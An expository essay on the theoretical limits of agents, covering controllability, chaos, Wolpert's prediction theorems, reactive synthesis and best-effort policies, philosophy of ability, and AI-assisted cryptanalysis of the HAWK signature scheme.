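An agent that can bring a system from any state to zero can't always bring it from zero to any state. Lecture notes from Purdue University call the first property *controllability* and the second *reachability*. In one of their examples, no series of actions leads from zero to certain states, yet every state goes to zero within two steps even if the agent does nothing. The two properties coincide when A is invertible, meaning that the system's own change from one step to the next loses no information. A is invertible in the example with x and y.

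A utility function that assigns 1 to ending at (3, 5) and 0 to everything else refutes the claim that every utility function is satisfiable at some level of intelligence, in much the same way as the dummy lock does. But the dummy lock's keys do nothing, while this agent has infinitely many effective actions and can reach infinitely many states.

### A ball between three discs

Some goals are difficult because the agent can't predict the results of its actions. In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger calculates how this limits even an arbitrarily intelligent player.

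He simplifies pinball to a ball that moves without friction between three discs of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm. The player launches the ball and wants it to bounce between the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d when it hits a disc. Because the disc is curved, the ball hits a surface tilted at a slightly different angle, by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disc, its path is off by at least

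2L/R × d = 5d.

After N bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, it reaches at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. A ball that should hit the centre of a disc could then miss the disc.

The same formula gives the value of better aim:

| Error at launch | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 |
| 0.1 mm | 4 |
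| 0.001 mm | 7 |
| Diameter of an atom | 12 |

Aiming ten million times more accurately, from a millimetre to the diameter of an atom, gains only ten bounces. Even greater accuracy doesn't help because, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and this error grows too.

Heninger concludes that nobody can make the ball bounce between the discs more than 12 times, which is right if it means that nobody can do so reliably. But a ball aimed exactly along the line between the centres of two discs would bounce between them forever, and a player might by luck come close enough to that line to get 20 bounces. The goal of 20 bounces is therefore satisfiable, even though no amount of intelligence makes it likely.

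Heninger acknowledges that skill still matters in real pinball. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at ramps that score points and return it, and avoid the chaotic parts of the board.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Some predictions would be impossible even without chaos. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were deterministic.

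Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question at 11 o'clock about the state of the universe at noon. Let V be the set of possible states at 11 in which the computer's answer is "yes", and let V′ be the set of states they become by noon. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside V′ at noon.

- If the computer answers "yes", the universe is in V at 11 and so in V′ at noon. The correct answer was "no".
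- If it answers "no", the universe is outside V at 11 and, since different states stay different in a clockwork universe, outside V′ at noon. The correct answer was "yes".

The computer would still answer incorrectly with more computing power, or even if it were given the correct answer in advance. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) considers adding a second predictor for the questions the first cannot answer correctly, with an overseer to choose between the two predictors. The combination is itself a predictor, so there is also some question it cannot answer correctly.

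His second theorem is about two predictors, here called Alice and Bob, that people can set up independently. Bob has to say whether Alice answers "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob answers "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

Each theorem limits particular predictors, but Wolpert also proves that for every question of this kind, some possible device can answer it correctly. An onlooker could answer the question that defeats the computer by reading the computer's answer first. Like the endless row of doors, the theorems count only against the stronger claim, that one agent is enough for all goals. Wolpert grants that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible one.

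Wolpert extends the results to control. He says a device controls something if the device can force it to take any chosen value and correctly report having done so. Because control includes answering questions, no device can control itself. But an agent can reach a goal without being able to report that it has. It only needs to force the value, a weaker condition that Wolpert calls *semi-control*.

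### Steering without predicting

Heninger's limit of 12 bounces assumes that nobody touches the ball after the launch. An agent that can keep correcting the ball's path doesn't need to predict it far ahead. Suppose it can measure and correct the error to within 0.1 mm at every bounce. If the error grows exactly fivefold between bounces, it reaches 0.5 mm by the next one, and the agent reduces it to 0.1 mm again. The agent can repeat this indefinitely. Without these corrections, it would have to aim the launch to within about 10⁻⁷² metres to get 100 bounces.

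The information needed for such steering has an exact minimum. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, describe the *data-rate theorem* for linear systems without noise. To stabilize such a system, the controller must receive at least

log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + … bits per step,

where each λ is a factor by which errors grow, counting only factors greater than 1. For a single factor of 5, this is about 2.3 bits. The reason is that the range of possible errors becomes five times as wide at each step, so the controller has to find out which fifth of the range the error is in. Two bits distinguish only four cases, which is too few. Over 100 bounces, the total is about 232 bits. With feedback, they can arrive a few at a time, whereas an agent that only aims the launch needs all of them at the start.

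Chaos can make steering easier, because small pushes have large effects. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how small adjustments can turn chaotic motion into repeating motion. The controller waits until the system passes close to the desired motion, then nudges it to keep it there. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the “butterfly effect”) to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment that used this sensitivity to direct a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) discusses such methods for keeping a spacecraft in orbit near L5, a point where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon lets it hold its position relative to both.

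The online essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* disputes arguments that chaos keeps a superintelligence from being much more capable than humans. It points out that some chaotic systems can be controlled. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright. The essay also argues that the same reasoning would show that humans can't make plans, even though they do.

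AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts part of this reply. People can influence the weather by seeding clouds, for example, but they would have to make daily adjustments as new uncertainties grow. It argues that, without such corrections, an AI can't say one sentence to one person and rely on a long chain of consequences to end in a particular outcome.

Steering a chaotic system therefore works only if the agent can keep observing it and acting on it. A pinball player can do neither precisely enough while the ball is between the discs. The agent's actions must also affect the error it needs to correct. If every action changes x and y equally, feedback can't correct the difference between them. Shinbrot and colleagues likewise claim only to reach *accessible* states. Steering also doesn't help if the goal is to predict the system without influencing it. For example,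 an agent that had to state today a town's exact temperature at noon in 60 days, while leaving the weather alone, could succeed only by a lucky guess.

### Limits that more resources or time could lift

Whether a limit is permanent depends on which changes would lift it. The table compares some of the goals discussed above.

| Goal | Obstacle | Possible by luck? | What would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
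| Reply from Mars within a minute | Speed of light | No | Nothing |
| Reach (3, 5) when every action adds equally | Missing control | No | A different way to act |
| 100 bounces from one launch | Chaos | Yes | Corrections along the way |
| Find a file with a hash of zero | Amount of computing | Yes | More computing or a better method |

The first two goals refute the universal claim. A law of nature rules out the reply from Mars, which is one side of Deutsch's dichotomy. The available actions rule out (3, 5), but this obstacle is permanent only as long as that set of actions is part of the goal. The last two goals don't refute the claim, because some policy could reach each of them, although an agent may have almost no chance of doing so.

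A deadline can turn a shortage of resources into an impossibility. Suppose a calculation takes 10⁶⁰ operations. The ultimate laptop would need about 58 years, so no one-kilogram computer can finish it within a year. If the work can be divided, a 60-kilogram computer of the same kind could. But if nobody can build such a machine in time, finishing within a year is impossible with today's resources, even though no law of nature forbids the calculation itself.

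This case can refute the universal claim only if the computer counts as part of the environment rather than part of the agent. If the claim allows any physically possible agent, one that starts with a 60-kilogram ultimate computer meets the deadline. If every agent has to start with today's machines, some calculations are too long for any agent to finish in time, and greater intelligence helps only if a shorter method exists.

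## Can a goal be possible and still not be enforceable?

An agent may be unable to guarantee a goal even when logic and physics both allow it. Suppose that in each round of a game, an agent picks 0 or 1, and then its environment picks 0 or 1. The agent's goal is for the two picks to match in at least one round. The goal is satisfiable, because any round could end in a match. Whether the agent can guarantee a match depends on how the environment picks.

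An opponent who sees the agent's pick can always choose the other number and so prevent a match forever. If a fair coin picks instead, each round has an even chance of a match, and the chance of at least one match within ten rounds is

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 1,023/1,024 ≈ 99.9%.

If the agent picks second, it can copy the opponent's number and win in the first round.

| What picks the other number | Agent's best chance of a match within ten rounds |
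|---|---|
| An opponent, after seeing the agent's pick | 0% |
| A coin | 99.9% |
| An opponent, at the same time as the agent | 99.9% |
| An opponent, before the agent | 100% |

When both sides pick at the same time, the agent gets its 99.9% by choosing with a coin toss that the opponent can't predict. The four versions differ only in the opponent and the order of play, so the agent can be equally intelligent in all of them.

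Researchers in *formal methods*, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and check what systems do, call a goal a *specification*, an enforceable goal *realizable*, and one possible course of events a *run*. With π for the agent's policy and e for the environment's behaviour, satisfiable and enforceable goals differ in one quantifier:

- Satisfiable: ∃π ∃e (π and e together meet the goal)
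- Enforceable: ∃π ∀e (π and e together meet the goal)

The coin doesn't make the goal enforceable in this strict sense, because it could land on the wrong side every time, even though the probability of that is zero. If an environment can behave in only one way, each fixed policy has only one possible outcome, so any satisfiable goal is also enforceable. A goal can therefore be satisfiable but not enforceable only if the environment could behave in more than one way, because of chance, another agent's choices, or the agent's own uncertainty about which environment it is in.

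### From circuits to hostile environments

Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the distinction to a problem about circuits that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. The task is to decide whether any circuit can meet a given description of how its outputs should relate to its inputs, for every endless series of inputs, and to construct one if so. The circuit has to produce each output before it sees later inputs. In 1969, Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as a game between the circuit and its environment, and Michael Rabin solved it with infinite trees that branch with every possible input.

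Interest revived after Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to describe programs that run indefinitely. Pnueli (2006) recalls in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable. Their methods found a run that met the specification and extracted a program from it, but such a program is acceptable only if the environment fully cooperates.

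Pnueli gives two reasons why a specification may be unrealizable. It may be inconsistent, such as requiring a signal to be on and off at once, or it may require clairvoyance, such as requiring a system's output now to equal its input at the next step. The second requirement is consistent, and a lucky system could meet it for a while, or even forever. In the late 1980s, Pnueli and Roni Rosner required a program to meet its specification in every possible environment, including hostile ones, and this became the standard meaning of "realizable".

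*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes an arbiter, a device that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. The arbiter must answer every request, but an outside signal determines when it can grant access. If the signal never comes, the arbiter can't meet the specification, even if it knows this in advance.

*History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) discusses a weaker standard for such cases, "good-enough" synthesis, which requires a policy to succeed only on those series of inputs for which some series of outputs would succeed. An arbiter with a single client would meet this standard by granting access whenever the signal is on. The standard doesn't help in the matching game. Every series of picks by the opponent has a series that would match it, so the agent must still match them all, and it has to pick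 before it knows what the opponent will do.

### One opponent that defeats every agent

If no policy of the agent enforces a goal written in temporal logic, then a single policy of the environment can prevent the goal whatever the agent does. Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues state this theorem, known as *determinacy*, in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*. It assumes that each side sees the other's moves and can have as much memory as it needs.

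In the matching game, the opponent that always picks the other number defeats every agent that picks first. An unenforceable goal of this kind is therefore impossible in at least one environment. If that opponent is a fixed part of the environment, a utility function that assigns 1 to a match is a counterexample to the claim that every utility function is satisfiable, but it isn't one if the agent might be playing against a coin.

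In tic-tac-toe, for example, checking every possible continuation shows that either player can avoid losing, so neither can force a win. Winning is satisfiable but not enforceable for each player, while getting at least a draw is enforceable for both.

Against an opponent who moves at random, an agent that goes first can still win about 99.5% of its games. It starts in a corner, and can then force a win unless the opponent takes the centre, which happens one time in eight. If it does happen, the agent takes the middle square of one of the sides next to its corner and threatens to complete a line. The opponent has to find the one square out of six that blocks it, then the one square out of four that blocks the agent's next threat. The chance of a random opponent doing all this is

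1/8 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/192.

The same agent never wins against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and no abler agent would either.

### Two doors and one choice

Sometimes an agent can reach its goal in every possible environment, but no single policy works in all of them. Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors and can open only one. In one world, the left door leads to a prize and the right door to a pit, and in the other world the two are swapped. Each world has a policy that is certain to win the prize, but no single policy is certain to win it in both. An agent with no clue about which world it is in can do no better than guess, however intelligent it is. If it could look behind one door before choosing which to open, it could enforce the goal.

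Determinacy fails here because the environment can be only one of two fixed worlds, and neither defeats every agent. An environment that could move the prize away from whichever door the agent chose would defeat every agent.

Kupferman and colleagues study this situation by limiting the number of states, and so the memory, that an environment can have. In one of their examples, put in everyday terms, an agent must announce at every step whether a lamp will be on at the next step. If the environment has only one state, the lamp is either always on or always off, and each case has a perfect policy. But the agent must make its first announcement before seeing the lamp, so no single policy is right in both cases. They prove that for every number k, there is a goal that can be reached in each environment with up to k states, but no single policy reaches it in all of them.

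The difficulty disappears if early mistakes don't matter. If the agent only has to announce correctly from some point on, it can look at the lamp once and keep announcing what it saw. More generally, Kupferman and colleagues consider goals that a run still meets no matter what is added to its beginning. For such a goal, if every environment with up to k states has a successful policy, one policy succeeds in all of them. It starts with a fixed, finite series of test moves, whose results show how the environment will behave from then on, and then follows the policy for that environment. The length of the series can be exponential in k. At the two doors, the agent can't run such a test because opening a door is both the test and the final choice.

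### Enforceable goals need only finite memory

One theorem in this field comes close to the universal claim. It concerns goals in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which describes endless series of steps. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the client has sent a request", using "and", "or", "not" and these operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
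| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step until then |

If a means that the agent picked 1 in the current round and e that the environment did, the goal of the matching game is F(a ↔ e). Finkbeiner uses an arbiter with two clients as an example. With r₁ and r₂ for the clients' requests and g₁ and g₂ for the arbiter's grants, its goal has three parts:

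- G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): the arbiter never gives both clients a grant at once.
- G(r₁ → F g₁): it eventually answers every request from client 1.
- G(r₂ → F g₂): it eventually answers every request from client 2.

Finkbeiner presents a five-state machine that tracks the requests and enforces this goal. A much simpler machine ignores the requests and grants the resource to the two clients in turn, so it has to store only whose turn it is. The goal is no longer enforceable if a client can keep the resource forever because, as Pnueli points out, an arbiter that has given it to one client then can't serve any other.

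The theorem is that if any policy enforces an LTL goal, a policy with finite memory enforces it. The proof also gives a method for finding such a policy:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step and tracks which parts of the goal are still unmet.
2. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each step of the run leads to exactly one next state.
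3. Treat the states as positions in a game in which the agent and the environment take turns.
4. Calculate from which positions the agent can force success, and which moves achieve this.

The matching game has two positions, "no match yet" and "matched". The calculation starts with a set containing only the successful position, "matched", and keeps adding positions from which the agent can force the game into that set. If the opponent picks second, it can always keep the game at "no match yet", so the calculation adds nothing and the goal isn't enforceable. If the agent picks second, it always has a pick that leads to "matched", so the calculation adds "no match yet" and the goal is enforceable. Goals about what happens repeatedly need a longer calculation of the same kind.

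The agent's best move depends only on the current position and, if the environment moves first, on the environment's latest move. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember the whole history, and the number of positions limits how much memory it needs. This number can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the first automaton can have exponentially many states and making it deterministic adds a second exponential.

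No method can avoid this growth for every goal. Kupferman and colleagues cite a result by Rosner that for every n there is a formula, with a length proportional to n, whose smallest successful machine has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. For n = 5, that is about 4 billion states. Storing the number of the current state in binary takes at least 2ⁿ bits of memory. This is only 32 bits for n = 5, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits for n = 300, or twice what Lloyd estimates all the matter in the observable universe can store. A finite policy can therefore be physically impossible to carry out.

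Finding a policy, or showing that none exists, is *2EXPTIME-complete*. A program can always do it in doubly exponential time, and the problem is as hard as any other that programs can solve within that limit. Some of those problems provably need that much time, so even a more ingenious program would need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Many practical specifications are easier. Finkbeiner mentions that programs have constructed an arbiter for a standard connection between parts of a chip, and a driver for an Intel network card.

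The theorem has the same form as the universal claim, since for every enforceable LTL goal, some finite amount of memory is enough. Rosner's result refutes the stronger claim that one amount is enough for all such goals. But the theorem assumes that some policy enforces the goal, so it provides no policy for winning the matching game against an opponent who picks second.

It also applies only to goals that an automaton with finitely many states can track. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) notes that Church didn't explicitly limit his problem to such systems, and that researchers narrowed it after Büchi and Landweber's solution. Suppose a user presses a button any number of times, and after they stop, a machine must ring a bell the same number of times. A machine with an unlimited counter can enforce this, but one with 1,000 states can't, because it can't tell all the numbers from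 0 to 1,000 apart.

The problem is even harder when agents that observe different things have to cooperate. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no program can decide, for every LTL goal, whether two such agents could enforce it together.

### The best an agent can do without a guarantee

When a goal isn't enforceable, the standard method reports this and returns no policy. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) argues that a system should still try to succeed when it can, a principle it calls "Never Give Up!" *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to build an arch of blocks while a person moves blocks too. The person can always take the arch apart, so no plan is certain to work. But a robot that gives up would fail even if the person were helpful or made mistakes.

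*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin) defines what it means for an agent to do its best without a guarantee of success. One policy *dominates* another if it succeeds in every environment where the other succeeds. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also succeeds in at least one environment where the other fails. A *best-effort policy* is one that no other policy strictly dominates.

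Comparing a policy with every other policy in every environment would be hopeless, but there is a simpler test. Every history of the game so far has one of three values:

- *Winning*: the agent can guarantee success from here.
- *Pending*: the agent can't guarantee success, but can still succeed if the environment behaves in a suitable way.
- *Losing*: the agent can no longer succeed.

A policy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the full value of every history it can lead to. It must guarantee success after a winning history and keep success possible after a pending one, but it can do anything after a losing one.

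A best-effort policy always exists, because an agent can combine two policies. After a winning history it follows one that forces success, and after a pending history it follows one that would succeed with the environment's help. If that help makes the history a winning one, the agent switches to the first policy. The button example had no best moment to press because waiting another step always increased the reward. Here a history has only three possible values, so a policy that gets the highest possible value from each can't be improved.

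If the goal is enforceable, the best-effort policies are exactly the ones that enforce it. A policy that enforces the goal succeeds in every environment, so no other policy can strictly dominate it. It strictly dominates any policy that fails in even one environment, so those policies aren't best-effort.

Finding a best-effort policy for an LTL goal is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so in theory it is no harder than finding a policy that guarantees the goal. Aminof and colleagues subtitled their paper "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". When the environment is described as a planning domain, a list of possible actions and reactions, the time needed is doubly exponential only in the goal and singly exponential in the domain. In practice, the extra computation can be small. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, compared three ways of computing best-effort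 policies for runs that end. The fastest outperformed leading tools that look only for policies with a guarantee.

### What "best effort" leaves open

A best-effort policy isn't necessarily the most likely to succeed, because the definition doesn't use probabilities. In the matching game with the agent picking first, every policy is best-effort, since the environment could produce a match in any round. Suppose the environment is a biased coin that picks 1 nine times out of ten. Always picking 1 gives a 90% chance of a match in the first round and always picking 0 gives 10%, yet neither policy dominates. In the two-door example, choosing either door is best-effort, even if the prize is usually behind the left one.

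If the agent could assume that one of the two worlds is ruled out, it would know which door to choose. An agent may also have several conflicting assumptions, and *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) extends best-effort policies to such cases.

If an assumption is written into a goal, an agent can meet the goal just because the assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues imagine a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach could keep this promise by injuring a player. Aminof and colleagues give a similar example with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, who has to load boxes onto a ship and hopes to be rescued. Under the port's rules, anyone who stops loading while boxes are waiting is dismantled. If the droid's goal is "if the port follows its rules, I survive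 until I am rescued", some policies that load nothing at the first step count as best-effort, because they could succeed in a port that breaks its rules. But such a policy can be certain to fail in a port that follows them. Aminof and colleagues avoid this by keeping the assumption out of the goal and using it to limit which environments count.

A best-effort policy can also give up a result that the agent could have guaranteed. In tic-tac-toe, a best-effort policy for winning may leave an opponent's two in a row unblocked, as long as the agent could still win if the opponent overlooked it. A sensible player would want above all to avoid losing, and then to win if the opponent makes a mistake.

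De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, address this by arranging goals in tiers. Each tier is at least as demanding as the one before, so a run that meets it also meets all the earlier ones. At every point, an *adaptive policy* enforces the hardest tier it can. Without giving up that guarantee, it also keeps open the hardest further tier it could reach if the environment cooperates. In tic-tac-toe, an agent with the tiers "don't lose" and "win" would block every threat and still take advantage of the opponent's mistakes.

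One example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. Its goal has three tiers: clean Office D, clean Lab II as well, and clean Lab II before Office D. The robot can reach the office freely, but it has to pass through security gates to get to the lab, and the building manager may close them while it is inside. At the start, the robot can therefore guarantee only the first tier. Under an adaptive policy, it takes the open route to Office D, cleans the office, and then cleans Lab II if the gates are still open.

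It wouldn't be enough for the robot to do its best for any one tier. A robot that aimed only to clean Office D could stop after cleaning it, and one that aimed only to clean both rooms could go to the lab first and get locked in. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive policy always exists. The time needed to find one grows only with the square of the number of tiers, although in the worst case it is doubly exponential in the size of the goals. The robot's third tier is satisfiable, but an adaptive policy gives it up from the start because going to the lab first would put the clean office at risk.

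## How far does more intelligence help?

Greater intelligence can help an agent find a successful policy and know that it will work, but it can't create one where none exists. Every goal in temporal logic has a best-effort policy, but an agent still has to find it. Whether a successful policy exists, whether the agent could find it, and whether the agent could know before acting that it will work are three separate questions, much like McCarthy and Hayes's senses of "can". A blind guess that opens a four-digit lock shows only that a successful policy existed.

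### Luck, ability and know-how

Philosophers disagree about whether a lucky success shows an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives two examples from Anthony Kenny, who thought it doesn't. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny could pick a card that was either red or black when asked, but he couldn't pick a red card when asked, or a black one.

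The card example is the more serious problem for the view that ability is a kind of possibility. If it is possible to draw a card that is red or black, then it is possible to draw a red one or possible to draw a black one. Ability doesn't follow this rule, and satisfiable goals differ from enforceable goals in the same way. With a shuffled pack lying face down, drawing a red card and drawing a black card are both satisfiable, but only drawing a card of either colour is enforceable.

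Several recent accounts therefore require reliable success. On Romy Jaster's view, people are able to do something if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. *Does success entail ability?* agrees that success doesn't strictly imply ability, but defends two related principles that make it tempting to think otherwise. Past success seems to show past ability, and "she can't" seems to imply "she won't". If ability depends on reliability, greater intelligence can give an agent the ability to reach a goal that was already satisfiable.

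Logics of "knowing how" set a stricter standard. In *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), an agent knows how to reach a goal if a single plan always reaches it from every state the agent might be starting in. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) also allows plans that branch on what the agent observes, as long as the agent acts the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

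Their example is a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Pills cure the pain if the patient doesn't have the allergy, and surgery isn't an option in that case. If the patient does have it, surgery is certain to work, while pills may work or do nothing. A doctor who can test for the allergy knows how to cure the pain, by testing first and then choosing pills or surgery. Without the test, the doctor knows only that a cure exists.

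*Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) adds that an agent may be unable to tell some of its plans apart. For example, someone who remembers the two steps of a procedure but not their order knows how to carry it out only if both orders work.

A person may also know how to do something without being able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski but arguably still knows how to. An agent can also achieve a goal without knowing it, as Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, if the goal concerns the real state of the world and the agent sees only part of that state. In one of the paper's examples, put in everyday terms, two rooms look identical but need different actions to move on. An agent without memory that always does the same thing in both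 gets stuck, while one that acts at random gets through with probability 1.

### Halving an exponent

Better search can make an enormous difference. Suppose the goal is to find an 80-bit key, which has 2⁸⁰ or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, and a computer can test a trillion of them per second. Testing them all takes

2⁸⁰ / 10¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 38,000 years.

A method that halves the exponent needs only 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion.

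| Improvement | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 38,000 years |
| Computer 1,000 times faster | 38 years |
| Computer a million times faster | 14 days |
| Method that halves the exponent | 1.1 seconds |

The policy "enter the right key" existed from the start, so the better method changes only whether an agent can find it. But if the key has 160 bits, even the better method needs 2⁸⁰ steps, which again takes 38,000 years.

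An AI model made a gain of this kind in 2026. HAWK was a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in its mathematics could attack it, but they had not established whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found one while working with a researcher. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which took about 60 hours and about $100,000 to find.

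The model worked as several agents that exchanged messages. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published its results (The Hacker News, 2026). Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

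The same model also improved an attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code against the smallest version and see whether it recovers the key. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* calls verification the bottleneck, since AI models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

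### Better inference and better experiments

An agent can also get more out of the evidence it already has. A doctor without the allergy test could give the pills first. If the pain continued, the doctor could infer that the patient has the allergy and that surgery would work. This plan is certain to succeed, but only if the doctor makes that inference. The plans in Fervari and colleagues' logic can't include this step, because they depend on what the doctor can currently distinguish, not on what has happened before.

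Choosing better experiments can help even more. Suppose a locksmith who knows the 80-bit key answers one yes-or-no question a day. An agent that guesses a whole key each day rules out one candidate at a time, while one that asks about a single bit each day halves the remaining candidates and has the key after 80 days.

### Where the gain stops

No agent can be certain of finding the key with fewer than 80 answers, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. If the key was chosen at random and the agent has to enter it after 60 days, with 60 answers, its chance of being right is at most 2⁶⁰/2⁸⁰, or about one in a million. Thinking faster between answers doesn't improve that chance. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about agents in complex environments, which have to learn some things while acting and can learn them only as fast as the speed of interaction allows.

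The attack on weakened AES shows how missing information can cancel a gain in computing speed. The model made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker still needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted under the secret key. Collecting these at a trillion per second would take about 1.3 trillion years.

Irreversible mistakes set another limit, because an agent may have to take a risk to learn that it is a risk. The standard of *asymptotic optimality* requires a learning agent to eventually do as well as the best policy in every environment that a program could produce. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong form of this standard for any computable discounting rule. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) described an agent, Inq, that does meet it, provided Inq plans only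 a bounded distance ahead. Inq sometimes explores at random, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn.

But the standard compares an agent with the best policy *from its current position*. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy would do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that exploration is a serious problem for an asymptotically optimal agent if the environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Such an agent keeps trying everything, because an option it has neglected might turn out to be better. Any event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or eventually become impossible for the agent to bring about. If each try of a dangerous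 action carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

A policy that avoids the danger may exist, but this kind of trial and error is a bad way to look for it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who supplies information the agent could not safely gather itself. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less.

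### Competence requires knowledge of the world

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well at many goals must have learned a lot about its environment. They measure performance by the failure rate δ relative to the best policy, so impossible goals don't count against an agent. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses a similar measure but excludes such goals as "trivially unsatisfiable".

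The theorem is about *transition probabilities*, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Together these make up a *world model*. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. They also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is irreversible.

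The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps, or sub-goals, that the agent must achieve in order. If an agent's failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and the agent's goal is to pull it ten times and have it work either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. For r = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, and for r = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" between r = 6 and r = 7. Anyone who watches it can conclude from its choices alone that the lever typically works about seven times in ten.

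For a transition with a probability of 50%, the bound gives these depths:

| Failure rate | Depth for an error of at most 0.1 | Depth for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 | 5,001 |
| 50% | 101 | 10,001 |
| 90% | 501 | 50,001 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model of its environment if it does so on deep enough goals. But the model can still be inaccurate about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, the model of an agent that is perfect on goals up to depth 51 can be off by about 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the true probability.

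An agent that aims only at the next step needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that it can choose perfectly even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To choose between two levers, for example, it needs to know only which is more likely to work, not how likely either is.

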